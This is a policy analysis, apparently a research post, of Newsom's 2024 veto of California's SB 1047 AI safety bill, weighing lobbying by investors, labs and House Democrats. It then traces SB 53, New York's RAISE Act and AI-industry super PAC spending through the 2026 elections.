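| Center for AI Safety, likely voters in California | Commissioned by a sponsor of the bill | 77% | – |
| YouGov, national | Cited by the bill's supporters | nearly 80% | – |
| AI Policy Institute, earlier poll | The institute's own wording | 59% | 20% |
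| AI Policy Institute with Dean Ball | Wording agreed with a critic, arguments in random order | 62% | 25% |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Stressed fines for startups and companies leaving the state | 28% | 46% |

The Chamber's poll question described a new state agency and said small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines. It then mentioned the argument that companies would move jobs and investment out of California, but left out the other side's case. Hardly any startup could have faced such a fine, so the poll mainly shows that people dislike a bill when they hear only bad things about it.

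The poll with Ball deserves the most weight. The AI Policy Institute favors regulation and Ball had criticized the bill since the spring, so each had a reason to object to wording that helped the other. Support was 68 percent among Democrats, 58 percent among independents and 53 percent among Republicans. The lead was 37 points, compared with 39 in the institute's own earlier poll, so the institute's original wording had not distorted the answers much. Wiener claimed in 2025 that support was "pushing 80%" and that this included polling done jointly with opponents, but the joint poll had found 62 percent.

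Few of these voters would have chosen a governor based on SB 1047. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, conceded that most people hadn't thought about it. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who interviewed Wiener, compared polls on AI to asking people whether quasars will end the world. Newsom could veto a popular bill with little political risk because the people who cared most about it were mainly in the industry, the AI safety movement and Hollywood, where more than 125 entertainers had asked him to sign it.

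Newsom vetoed the bill on a Sunday, during a San Francisco 49ers football game. Ball suspected that he chose that time so that fewer people would notice, but Newsom had only one day left to act on it, and he issued a long press release and what Wiener called the longest veto message he had ever seen.

### Did the investors persuade him?

There is no visible sign that Newsom changed his mind after the investors reached him, which would be the best evidence that they had persuaded him. He had warned against overregulation in May, and nobody has reported that he ever leaned toward signing. If they had persuaded him, his reasons should also have resembled theirs, and one did. At Dreamforce he used the phrase "chilling effect", which Tan and a16z had been using since June and which appeared in the veto petition that opponents were circulating that week. But it is also a common legal expression,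 and he did not use it in his veto message.

In some ways, the veto message was bad news for startups. If California regulated AI by its uses, the rules would apply to companies that build products on other people's models, including many that a16z and Y Combinator had funded. Ball, who was glad to see SB 1047 fail, worried about separate rules for AI in dentistry, construction and plumbing. He pointed out that Newsom's executive order already required would-be state contractors to list their relevant uses of generative AI. Newsom also signed AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data and has no exemption for small or open-weight developers. His signing it suggests that he was not simply taking instructions from a16z.

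The case that investors swayed Newsom therefore rests on their access to him and their money. Conway knew Newsom well, and a16z had probably hired one of his closest advisers. According to the Los Angeles Times, more than half a dozen technology executives and investors, including Conway, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Reed Hastings of Netflix, had each given over $100,000 to help Newsom survive the 2021 recall. Most of these donors were known for running companies rather than investing, and their positions on SB 1047 are mostly unknown.

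White and Korte's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* contains the most specific testimony for this explanation, a remark by the consultant Catie Stewart about a presidential hopeful's fear of angering technology donors. But she was describing the pressures on a governor in general and did not report anything Newsom had said or done. Hoffman and Tan praised Newsom after the veto, which shows only that they liked the result.

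### Did the labs?

Supporters of the bill more often blamed the large companies. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, wrote in *Newsom Touts Regulating Tech While Vetoing Bills Actually Regulating It* that Newsom had "listened to the Metas, Googles, and OpenAIs of the world". Teri Olle of Economic Security California blamed the "deep pocketed tech industry", and Jacobin blamed a pressure campaign by the industry as a whole. Gary Marcus told KQED for *California Blinks* that the biggest companies had become so rich that few American politicians would take them on.

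The labs' wishes probably did not decide the matter. Newsom contradicted OpenAI's demand for federal rules in writing, when he could have endorsed it or kept quiet. He had also signed several laws that the largest companies disliked. One was SB 976, signed that same month, which limits "addictive feeds" for minors. Chamber of Progress, whose members included Meta and Google, opposed it. When the trade group NetChoice sued over an earlier children's privacy law, Newsom complained angrily to technology executives in person.

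Newsom also accommodated tech companies at times. In August he took part in the deal that replaced the journalism bill, under which Google and the state expected to spend $250 million over five years, a fraction of what the bill might have cost the companies. He clearly listened to the AI labs, but they disagreed about SB 1047. Musk supported it and Anthropic thought its benefits probably outweighed its costs, so Newsom could not have satisfied them all.

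The labs' influence on Newsom is hard to separate from the investors'. Both groups wanted a veto and had ways to reach him, and there is no public record of the private calls that might distinguish their influence.

### Did Pelosi and the House Democrats?

The explanation with the best documentary evidence is opposition from House Democrats. They wrote directly to Newsom before the bill passed, and his veto message contains some of Lofgren's language. They also made a veto politically safer. In *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), a discussion published five days after the veto, Ball could not name a single federal policymaker who had come out for the bill. Because no prominent Democrat in Washington backed Wiener, Newsom could reject a bill from his own party's legislature without looking like the only Democrat siding with the industry.

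Yet Newsom rejected their view that Congress should handle the issue, and Pelosi does not seem to have known what reasons he would give for the veto. She thanked him for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia – not big tech" to dominate AI, though he had just criticized the bill for exempting the smaller models that such people would build. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, joked that California's Democrats weren't trying very hard to coordinate.

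The expected contest for Pelosi's seat might explain her statement, but there is no evidence that it influenced Newsom. He signed every Wiener bill that reached him in 2025, which Wiener said had never happened before, so a lasting grudge seems unlikely. The House Democrats probably gave Newsom arguments and political protection for a decision he was already inclined to make.

### Did he object to the bill on its merits?

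Newsom's office and Lofgren presented the veto as a disagreement about policy. Newsom's spokesman, Bob Salladay, told White and Korte that the governor rejects the "friend-or-enemy framing" about technology and believes California can both protect the public and encourage innovation. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly treated the veto message as sincere and welcomed its support for safety rules, though he also had to work with Newsom the following year.

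The message's argument that size is a poor test gained technical support in the weeks before the veto. In mid-September, while the bill was on Newsom's desk, OpenAI released its o1 models. Instead of relying only on more training, they performed better by using more computing power to write thousands of words of hidden reasoning before answering a question. Ball thought they did not appear to exceed SB 1047's threshold, although they were the most capable models available on benchmarks. The smaller version, o1-mini, might have been far below it. Nothing shows that Newsom had these models in mind, however.

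Newsom's veto message as a whole is harder to take at face value. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who had written against the bill with Ball, found it "extremely puzzling" that Newsom worried about innovation while complaining that the bill regulated too few models. Ball also saw many contradictions in the message. Both men had opposed the bill, so they had no motive to make the veto look bad.

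Mowshowitz asked whether Newsom would have signed the bill if it had also covered smaller models. Newsom almost certainly would not have, since broader coverage would have alarmed many more companies and strengthened his worry about a chilling effect. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, another safety bill from Wiener. Its main duties fall on labs with more than $500 million in revenue (Zeff 2025, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*). If Newsom could accept leaving out smaller developers in that bill, their omission can't have been his decisive objection to SB 1047.

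If Newsom mainly wanted a different test for coverage, he could also have asked for one. Wiener told KQED that he had met a16z, the large labs and several Stanford professors who opposed the bill, but that the governor's office had not engaged with his office while the bill was moving through the legislature. Governors often avoid commenting on bills before they reach their desk, so the silence isn't proof of bad faith. But Newsom had spoken about AI regulation in May, and he did not use the following months to get the kind of bill he later said he wanted.

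In 2024 Wiener complained that Newsom's veto message criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. A year later he told Zeff that the message had been "very comprehensive and thoughtful", but he was waiting for Newsom to sign SB 53 at the time and had reason to be polite. After Newsom signed it, Wiener was blunter on the Lawfare podcast. He said SB 1047 differed from SB 53 because it was a liability law, and "that didn't fly". Newsom had not listed liability among his objections, so if Wiener was right, the message left out a serious one.

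The political scientist Thad Kousser gave KQED a more modest version of the merits explanation. Few people in Sacramento could predict what SB 1047 would do to the industry. Newsom had heard so many warnings from people who claimed to know that he may have decided wrongly vetoing the bill was safer than wrongly signing it. If so, the amount of opposition mattered even if no single argument convinced him.

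### Or was he always likely to veto it?

Newsom has been close to the technology industry for most of his career. Google's founders were guests at his 2008 wedding. In his 2013 book *Citizenville*, he describes being embarrassed, as mayor of San Francisco, to learn that Estonia was years ahead of his city in digital services. He has also said that he became interested in government partly because he was irritated by a rule that made him install a mop sink in his carpeted wine shop. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the state's labor federation, told the Los Angeles Times that his favorite word is "innovation".

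Newsom tended to accept rules about particular harms, such as deepfakes, and to resist those that might slow down a whole technology. In 2023 he vetoed a bill that would have required a human operator in heavy self-driving trucks, and he vetoed a second attempt the day before he vetoed SB 1047. The a16z campaign can't explain the truck vetoes. KQED's *Newsom Vetoes Most-Watched Children's AI Bill, Signs 16 Others Targeting Tech* reports that in October 2025 he vetoed a bill to restrict children's access to AI chatbots because he thought it might ban some tools for teenagers entirely. He signed many narrower AI bills, including 17 in the month before the SB 1047 veto by his office's count, though its list has 18.

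Newsom also had to protect the state budget, which depends heavily on income tax from wealthy residents. White and Korte connect the technology industry's booms and busts with California's recent swing from a huge surplus to a deficit. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told them that Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill against the wishes of the industry that causes the largest swings in that tax revenue. None of the three estimated what SB 1047 itself might cost the state. Stock investors showed no sign of alarm about the bill. Mowshowitz found no substantial movement in the shares of the large AI companies when the bill's chances fell on 17 September, or on the first trading day after the veto. Startups aren't publicly traded, so share prices are little evidence of how the bill would have affected them.

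Newsom's national ambitions are the least certain part of this explanation. According to Koretski's *Four takeaways from Gavin Newsom's new book, 'Young Man in a Hurry'*, he was openly considering a 2028 presidential run in 2026, around the time his memoir was published. But in September 2024 Kamala Harris was the Democratic nominee, and if she had won, he might have had to wait eight years. Ambition also gave him reasons to sign, since the bill was popular and would have made him the first governor to regulate the most powerful AI models. Ambition was a reason to veto the bill only if he valued donors and business leaders more than a popular achievement, which is what Stewart believed.

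White and Korte called the veto one of Newsom's "least surprising moves of the year", but they wrote this afterward, when most outcomes look more predictable than they were. Before Dreamforce, bettors had given the bill nearly an even chance. Ball thought the bettors were slow and that trading may have been too thin to mean much, but he too considered the veto obvious only after the "chilling effect" remark. White and Korte's judgment is well supported for the last twelve days before the veto, but less so for the summer, when the bill was still changing.

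Still, Newsom's own leanings explain more of the evidence than any outside pressure. He showed them in remarks he made before the investors' campaign, in his vetoes of unrelated bills, and in his fear of losing California's lead, which he expressed more consistently than any particular complaint about SB 1047. The opposition was also relevant. Cutler called him "actually quite risk-averse" and thought he was unlikely to sign, first because of the amount of organized local opposition, much of which the investors had helped to organize.

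## What do later AI safety bills show about who had influence?

Newsom signed another of Wiener's AI safety bills, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. a16z had objected to this bill too. Either the investors had less power over Newsom than the veto suggested, or SB 53 did not contain what they most wanted to stop.

Support in the legislature hardly changed between SB 1047 and SB 53. The Senate's last vote on SB 53 was 29–8, compared with 30–9 for SB 1047, though the two bills were very different.

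### What SB 53 kept and dropped

SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to publish plans for preventing catastrophes and follow them. They must also publish basic information about each new model and report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The biggest omission compared with SB 1047 is liability. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* contrasts SB 53's focus on transparency with SB 1047, which would have held large companies liable for catastrophic harm their models caused.

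| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Duty of reasonable care against catastrophe | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
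| Full shutdown | Yes | No |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or sooner in an emergency |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of a model's computing cost, then 30 percent, but only after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, even without harm |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and advisers | Employees |
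| CalCompute | Yes | Yes |

The legislature also weakened SB 53 before passing it. An earlier version required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in late August 2025. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million as well. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists further late changes: the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, contractors lost their whistleblower protection, and companies no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they used only internally.

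A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that just reaches $500 million. But the state can impose it on a company that ignores its own safety plan even if nobody gets hurt, which the final text of SB 1047 did not allow. Disaster victims can also still sue under ordinary tort law. Transformer points out that published safety plans might help them by showing a court what the industry considers reasonable care.

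### The expert group's report

The expert group Newsom announced on the day he vetoed SB 1047 released a draft report in March 2025 and the final version in June. According to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, the group called for transparency requirements and whistleblower protections, and warned that competition between companies was undermining safety. Transformer found that the recommendations mostly mirrored the policies Newsom had vetoed, except that the report had no serious discussion of legal liability.

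Wiener introduced SB 53 in January, before either version of the report appeared, but he later shaped the bill around its recommendations. This made the bill much harder for Newsom to reject, since he had commissioned the report. The report also explains why SB 53 had no liability rules, so lobbying in 2025 isn't needed to account for their absence. It doesn't explain why the audits were removed, because Transformer traces that provision to the report's "trust but verify" approach. Somebody wanted the bill to be weaker than the experts advised, but no public document identifies who asked for the audits to be cut.

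The report is also some evidence against the theory that Fei-Fei Li, one of the group's three leaders, was passing on a16z's views. She had opposed SB 1047, and a16z had invested in her company, but she put her name to a report recommending new state rules for AI developers, though a16z did not want states to make such rules. The report's lack of recommendations on liability would have suited the firm better, but Li had objected to liability in 2024 on behalf of universities and open-source programmers, and she had two co-leaders.

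### How the investors and labs responded

a16z objected mainly to a state making the rules. Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, told Reuters that the "biggest danger of SB 53" was the precedent of states leading instead of the federal government. In the remark, which Industry Insider — California also carried, he warned of "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes" that startups could not afford to navigate. SB 53 itself would have cost startups very little, since nearly all of them were far below the compute threshold. His argument works better as a warning about what other states might do.

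The firm also repeated its constitutional argument from August 2024. According to *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*, its head of AI policy and its chief legal officer wrote that many state AI bills risked breaching the limits on regulating trade between states. The bill no longer included jail or kill switches, the most memorable subjects of the 2024 campaign, so opponents could no longer use them as arguments.

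Y Combinator's part is less clear. Transformer names it among the opponents of SB 1047 but doesn't separate its position from the others'. Transformer reports that the industry's complaints had since shifted to paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws, and that opponents now made them mostly in Wiener's office rather than in public articles. In 2024 Wiener had waited for detailed proposals from both investment firms but received none.

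In a letter to Newsom on 11 August 2025 that did not name SB 53, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The European code requires companies to have safety frameworks but not to publish them in full, so the exemption would have removed the main point of SB 53. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, doubted that the company really wanted consistent rules and suspected it aimed to "make the number of bills go down".

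Meta called SB 53 "a positive step" after Newsom signed it. Neither KQED nor Transformer reports a position from Google on the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, which had fought SB 1047, also opposed SB 53, as did the Silicon Valley Leadership Group.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three weeks before Newsom signed it. KQED describes Anthropic as the first major developer to endorse the bill. The company would have preferred a federal law, but wrote that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

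### Had the investors already won?

*California's newly signed AI law just gave Big Tech exactly what it wanted* describes a shift from mandatory safety testing to voluntary disclosure after a year of intense lobbying. This is fair about testing, but disclosure under SB 53 is compulsory. The headline is also too strong, because a16z wanted no state law of this kind and OpenAI did not get the exemption it had asked for.

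The investors, though, had what they wanted on liability before the fight over SB 53 began. Midha had wanted no liability for developing models, and SB 53 creates no liability for a catastrophe. SB 53 also addresses a16z's complaint that SB 1047 would have given a startup with enough money for a very large training run the same duties as Google. Its revenue threshold exempts such a startup from most of the duties until it has large revenues.

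It is harder to tell how much credit the investors deserve. The veto ended SB 1047's liability rules, but the investors were only one of several groups that had wanted a veto. Wiener then chose not to propose liability rules again. The investors' 2024 campaign may have contributed to that choice, but so might his sense of what Newsom would accept, the report, or the hope of winning a lab's support.

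SB 53 focuses on public safety plans and resembles Anthropic's July 2024 proposals more closely than anything a16z wrote. It satisfies three of the four Anthropic requests that the legislature rejected in 2024: a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, no checks on customers who rent large computing clusters, and no catch-all category of harm. The main difference is that Anthropic had accepted liability after a catastrophe if a company's poor safety plan contributed to it. The final law is closer to a16z's position on liability.

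Newsom's signature on SB 53 also counts against the idea that donors could dictate his decisions on AI. While Newsom was considering the bill, Jim Steyer, who founded the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, told the Sacramento Bee that Newsom "needs money from the tech industry. That's really the equation." Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* quotes the remark and adds that Ron Conway was reportedly helping to fund Newsom's campaign to redraw California's congressional districts. So Newsom had at least as much reason to please technology donors in 2025 as in 2024, and he signed anyway. Donors may still have had an effect in 2024, because a donor who would fight a liability law might not bother to fight a disclosure law.

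### What else had changed by 2025

SB 53 is an imperfect test of the investors' power because it was weaker than SB 1047. Quieter opposition may have helped it pass, but opponents were quieter partly because of what the bill contained.

The models had also improved, and the governor, who had asked for an "empirical" basis in 2024, had more evidence to consider a year later. A California State Senate press release from Wiener quotes the expert group's finding that evidence of risks from weapons and loss of control had grown even between its March draft and its final report in June.

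Complying had also become easier. Most of the leading labs already published safety plans and model information, though inconsistently, and all the major ones except Meta had signed the European code. Lofgren, Pelosi and other House Democrats had made it politically safer for Newsom to veto SB 1047 in 2024, but neither KQED nor Transformer mentions them among the opponents of SB 53. If they did stay out of it, their absence could explain the different outcome just as well as any change in the investors' influence.

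### New York's RAISE Act

The second comparison is New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, by Assembly member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, signed it on 19 December. New York governors can negotiate changes to a bill after it passes, so opponents had six months to lobby Hochul.

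The version that passed resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53 did. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for training and prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

a16z campaigned against it through the American Innovators Network, an industry group it backed. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found contracts with lobbying firms worth more than $250,000 in state records for 2025. One contract promised "grassroots mobilization" through petitions, social media and community outreach. The group also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Its Google ads about the act appeared more than six million times, and some of its Facebook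 ads led to a form letter to the governor.

The New York campaign was similar to the 2024 campaign in California, but its professional side was easier to see. Lowe had described Y Combinator's founders' letter as having bubbled up from the community. In New York, a lobbying contract included the plan to recruit ordinary supporters. NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, both of which had been involved in the fight over SB 1047, asked Hochul for a veto.

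Bores made the same complaint as Wiener. He had sent early drafts to the leading AI companies, and some had replied in detail. But he told Transformer that "venture capital groups in California" had chosen not to exchange specific edits and were now among the most vocal groups spending money to kill the bill. Bores was a party to the fight, but he and Wiener, legislators in different states, independently described the investors this way.

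Hochul did not veto the bill. She first proposed replacing nearly all of it with California's language, and after legislators resisted, the two sides agreed on amendments that used SB 53 as the base:

- the $100 million spending test became a test of $500 million in annual revenue;
- the ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk disappeared;
- the maximum penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million, a tenth of the original amounts;
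- the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents stayed, and the state would set up a new office to oversee developers.

The revenue test mattered especially to investors. Transformer had named Safe Superintelligence, a lab with no products on sale, as a company that the spending test would probably cover but California's revenue test would not. a16z was an early investor in that lab, so it stood to gain from the amendment, but this doesn't show that it asked for the change.

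California's law is the closest source for the changes, because the new thresholds and the first penalty match it exactly. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the result, and Hochul may have wanted the two states to have similar rules. If so, the concessions in SB 53 also weakened New York's bill, and whoever obtained them in Sacramento influenced Albany without having to lobby there. The investors' campaign may have made Hochul more willing to negotiate, but they did not get the veto that they and the trade groups wanted.

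### From lobbying to elections

In August 2025, while SB 53 was still before the legislature, a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the launch of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, provided they don't coordinate with the candidates they support. McCune of a16z and Lehane of OpenAI had talked before the launch. In 2024 there was no evidence that the investors and labs had divided up the work against SB 1047, but now a16z and OpenAI's president were openly funding the same organization.

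The network started with about $100 million. Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Brockman and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. The unconfirmed figure for a16z's California lobbying in 2024 is far smaller than these sums. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the network's aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

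The network's first target was Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. It announced its campaign against him in November 2025, a month before Hochul had to decide on the RAISE Act, so the announcement could also have served as a warning to other politicians. Leading the Future later spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, over 25 times the $300,000 or so that Transformer had traced to the fight against AI bills in New York.

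A rival network, Public First, supported Bores. It favors stronger AI safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Stan puts its spending on Bores at about $15 million. That may be somewhat high, because *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports from federal records that the two networks together spent $21.3 million on the race, which would leave about $13 million for Public First. By either figure, more AI money went to supporting Bores than to opposing him.

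He lost in June 2026, finishing second to Micah Lasher. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the voters did not choose an opponent of regulation. Leading the Future could show other legislators that writing an AI safety law might bring millions of dollars in attack ads, but not that the ads had decided the race or produced a friendlier member of Congress.

The networks became more cautious after that. Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of their direct spending by late October had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the money crypto and AI super PACs put into competitive races had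 backed losing candidates.

These defeats are weak evidence about AI safety laws. Democrats won control of Congress that night, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) connects some of their victories to anger about data centers. Many voters were probably thinking about electricity bills and jobs rather than catastrophic risk. Still, a super PAC like this depends partly on politicians' fear of it, and visible losses reduce that fear. Leading the Future finished the election with a little over $20 million left.

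Wiener did better than Bores, winning Pelosi's old seat in November against Connie Chan, a San Francisco supervisor whom Pelosi had endorsed (CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026) projected the result). The endorsement is consistent with the suspicion that Pelosi's opposition to SB 1047 was partly due to rivalry, though she could have preferred Chan for many other reasons.

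Public First Action, the network's nonprofit arm, put more than $3 million behind Wiener. *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* (Zhou, 2026) reported the support in October. His opponents criticized it because much of the group's funding came from Anthropic, although Anthropic had stipulated that its donations could not go toward elections. Wiener answered that the group supported him because he was the first legislator to introduce and pass AI regulation, according to *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (Newsroom America, 2026). Leading the Future does not seem to have spent heavily against him, even though he wrote both California bills that a16z opposed.

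### The push to override state laws

Fighting state bills one at a time is expensive, and by the end of 2025 the two largest campaigns had failed to prevent a law. A federal law could override such rules in every state at once, which is called pre-emption. Leading the Future's main policy goal is to replace the states' rules with light national ones.

The industry had already tried once to block state AI laws through federal action. In mid-2025, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. On 11 December, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. He also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with onerous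 laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Hochul still signed the act, but the threat may have given her another reason to prefer a milder text.

The 2026 elections made pre-emption on the investors' terms harder to achieve. *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick* (Pho, 2026) says the new Democratic majority appears ready to regulate AI comprehensively, though Wiener may have little say in how as a first-term member. Wiener told MIT Technology Review that he opposed broad pre-emption and wanted a strong federal regulator, with testing, audits and a kill switch requirement. He cited as a model a proposal by Ro Khanna, one of the eight House Democrats who had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047.
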